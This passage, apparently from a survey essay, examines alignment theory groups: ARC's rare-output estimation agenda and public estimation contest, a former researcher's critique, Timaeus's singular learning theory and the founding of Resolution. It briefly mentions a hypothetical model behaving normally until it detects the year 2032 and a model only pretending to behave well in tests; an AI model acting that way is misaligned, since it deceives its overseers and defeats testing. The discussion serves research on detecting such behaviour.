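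In a 432-parameter network that handles lists of ten numbers, ARC's researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far. They used what they had learned to build a larger network by hand that is more accurate than the trained one, but they still could not use their understanding to estimate how often the trained network is right. ARC says that even matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. A group that aimed only to "understand" the network, without having to estimate its accuracy, could have reported the neurons as a success.

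ARC has also tested its work on small language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two methods. One extrapolated from the model's internal values, in the spirit of ARC's agenda. The other searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrected for that selection. Both beat simple sampling, but the search method did better. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) still argued that using the model's internal values is more promising for the cases that matter most, such as a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. That may be right, but the experiment did not directly support it.

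| Problem | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Certain random geometric regions, logic formulas and matrices | ARC's methods compete with sampling |
| Very wide random networks | ARC's method beats sampling |
| Trained network with 10 parameters | ARC's analysis is far cheaper than sampling |
| Trained network with 32 parameters | ARC's analysis is about as efficient as sampling |
| Trained network with 432 parameters | ARC has no competitive method |
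| Small language models | The method inspired by ARC's ideas beats simple sampling but loses to a search for suitable inputs |

The largest AI models have trillions of parameters, so the distance still to go is enormous.

### A contest to improve on ARC's methods

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs technical competitions, invited the public to improve on these results. Contestants receive the values of a random network and must predict its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* permits any method, including sampling, although ARC expects the best possible one to be mechanistic. AIcrowd bases the final ranking on networks that no contestant has seen, which discourages tuning programs to the practice set.

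The first full round used networks with 32 layers, where ARC's approach did poorly. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, reports that a simple version of the approach had about 40 times the error of ordinary sampling. The gain from ARC's more elaborate version shrank from 46-fold in networks with four layers to 1.3-fold in networks with 32. The best published entries instead ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, though several contestants found ARC's kind of calculation useful as an aid to sampling.

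The survey leaves open the important question of whether the methods at the top of the leaderboard were mechanistic. The teams that used them had far smaller errors than any in the published entries, but they published nothing, so nobody outside those teams knows the answer.

For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep. ARC's approach works best on wide, shallow networks, so the change should help it, and a better result would not cancel the earlier failure. The round closed to entries on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

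Few theory groups have arranged such a public test of their own methods. Hundreds of programs from strangers gave ARC detailed evidence about where its approach fails, whereas Open Philanthropy had to recruit reviewers to find the gaps in MIRI's proofs. But the contest could not show whether ARC's goal matters for AI safety. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an outside researcher's notes on the agenda, calls it "pretty unclear + confusing" why a solution would be so valuable.

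### A critic from inside ARC

The most thorough criticism of ARC's larger plan came from David Matolcsi, who worked there as a researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. ARC supported him while he wrote up his objections, then drew attention to them on its blog.

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, was most worried about brute facts, which have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because those words appeared together in its training data. But ARC cannot accept "the model behaves well in tests" as a brute fact, because a model that was only pretending would also behave well in tests. Matolcsi saw no good way to separate the brute facts ARC could accept from those it could not.

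Rewarding a program for finding deeper explanations could also keep it from reaching the part of the network that matters for safety. For example, a model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. The program could then use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory.

A researcher at ARC first answered the criticism by saying that the group could develop its explanations before dealing with such facts. After more thought and discussion with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic use of the explanations in alignment could avoid these facts, and that it was worth working on both problems in parallel to some extent.

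Christiano, who had headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He replied to Matolcsi that ARC's position had become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the data as given. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing many games. If it fails, ARC can no longer excuse the failure by calling the queen's value a brute fact.

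Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the new plan, so ARC had lost its best-informed critic by the time it had an answer for him. Soon after he joined ARC, he had volunteered to write public explanations of the old plan, but he never felt that he understood Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu well enough to finish one. He thinks this is a large part of why ARC published so little about its plans. The sampling target makes criticism easier, because a critic can test part of the agenda without working out what Christiano and Xu think about the rest.

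Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. That is much less than the three or four years MIRI took to give up on its 2017 programme, but ARC will still have to decide what counts as failure.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

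Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network can produce nearly the same behaviour. A simple example is a network with one adjustable value, w, between −1 and 1. If the network's error is w², the error stays below 0.0001 only when w is within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the range. If the error is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, or 10% of the range. The theory measures this difference with the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A lower coefficient means that more of the possible settings have low error. An ideal learner that weighs every setting by how well it fits the data tends to favour solutions with lower coefficients, sometimes over slightly more accurate ones.

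Researchers can estimate the coefficient as a network trains and check whether it changes when the network learns something new. The theory could fail this test because companies do not train networks the way the ideal learner learns.

Timaeus sought outside contact from the start, running online seminars and trying to interest academics. Daniel Murfet, who helped bring the theory into alignment, gave up a tenured post, one of the most secure jobs in research, for a job at Timaeus that depended on donors. Timaeus could hire a team, which tenure would not have paid for. In 2025 it advertised full-time jobs for researchers and engineers at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. An agenda that needs experiments on language models may benefit more from such colleagues than from a guaranteed salary for one person.

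### From small groups to Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders founded Resolution with Geoffrey Irving and other members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. They first called it Sequent but changed the name about two weeks later because a friend's company was already using it, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Resolution argues that no existing theory nonprofit, including Timaeus, has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. The founders blame a lack of scale more than bad ideas. Small groups cannot easily afford the engineers, computing and security needed to work with the best models, and they exchange ideas too slowly. If superintelligence is three years away, two groups that compare notes every six months will do so only six times before it arrives.

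The founders hoped to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Coefficient Giving soon gave them more. According to Resolution, the grant is $108 million plus a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. The first part is about 14 times what MIRI spent in its most expensive year. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. In 2016 the same funder consulted outside reviewers before giving MIRI a far smaller grant.

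Resolution's funding is secure by most of the measures that matter. The grant covers its whole budget, and the published conditions do not require favourable results, so Resolution can report that alignment is harder than people hoped without losing the second part of the grant. The founders say they want that freedom. But Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and Resolution intends to seek much larger sums once it can show that its partly automated research works. This may tempt it to overstate how well that research works.

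Resolution's agendas are less secure than its budget. A few research directors will have substantial freedom to choose their problems and staff, but all report to Irving. Which agendas Resolution pursues will depend on which directors join, so an idea without a senior supporter may never be pursued. MIRI's agent-foundations team also had considerable freedom until MIRI's leaders lost hope.

The founders worry that a large organisation like theirs could make everyone's research more alike, a "pull to uniformity" they see in AI companies. Besides giving the directors autonomy, they plan to publish openly by default, support other groups and pass on a small part of their grant. But Resolution has already combined two independent teams, and the founders admit they may draw scarce senior researchers away from other groups. They also do not plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring, which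 leaves that job to smaller and poorer organisations.

### Does a measurable target narrow the theory?

A measurable target may lead researchers to work on whatever improves the score, and ARC's contest provides some evidence of this. One entrant gained a factor of two just by storing numbers in a less precise format, which the scoring system penalised half as much. Choosing the random inputs more cleverly gained only a factor of 1.73. Other entrants worked out how the organisers had calculated the answers.

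ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $20,000 of the second round's prizes for the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding, and discourage opaque code and finely tuned constants. The prize rewards ideas that the score might miss, but it also brings back the judgement of people who already favour mechanistic methods.

ARC's own research may also be drawn toward work with a clear score. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, reports that ARC has made most of its progress on estimating the behaviour of random networks, where success is easy to score. The full plan also requires recognising the structure that training adds, but ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The researcher says that continued failure there would be a serious warning sign. ARC has also spent very little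 time on real-world inputs, and the researcher thinks the most neglected part of the plan is the question of what an AI should be aligned to.

This order is reasonable because a theorist can hardly explain trained networks before random ones, and it is difficult to plan how to use a tool that does not exist yet. But ARC could spend years improving its score on random networks without learning whether the later steps are possible. The trained network with 432 parameters is a useful safeguard against this, because success on random networks will not be enough to solve it.

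ARC and Timaeus were also easier to support. Both study the kind of AI that companies build, and their leaders had reputations that a sceptical funder could recognise. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and became a standard alignment method. Irving also did important early work on it. These researchers are more like the established scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose than like MIRI's recruits, so their success in raising money is weak evidence of how funders would treat an unknown researcher with an equally odd idea.

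Researchers in agent foundations would also have had trouble adopting a target like ARC's. Logical induction guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, so a theorist could explain away any poor result by saying the program needed more time. Some other parts of the agenda were easier to test. MIRI's researchers could in principle have tried their method for self-updating software on a real program, as one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had suggested.
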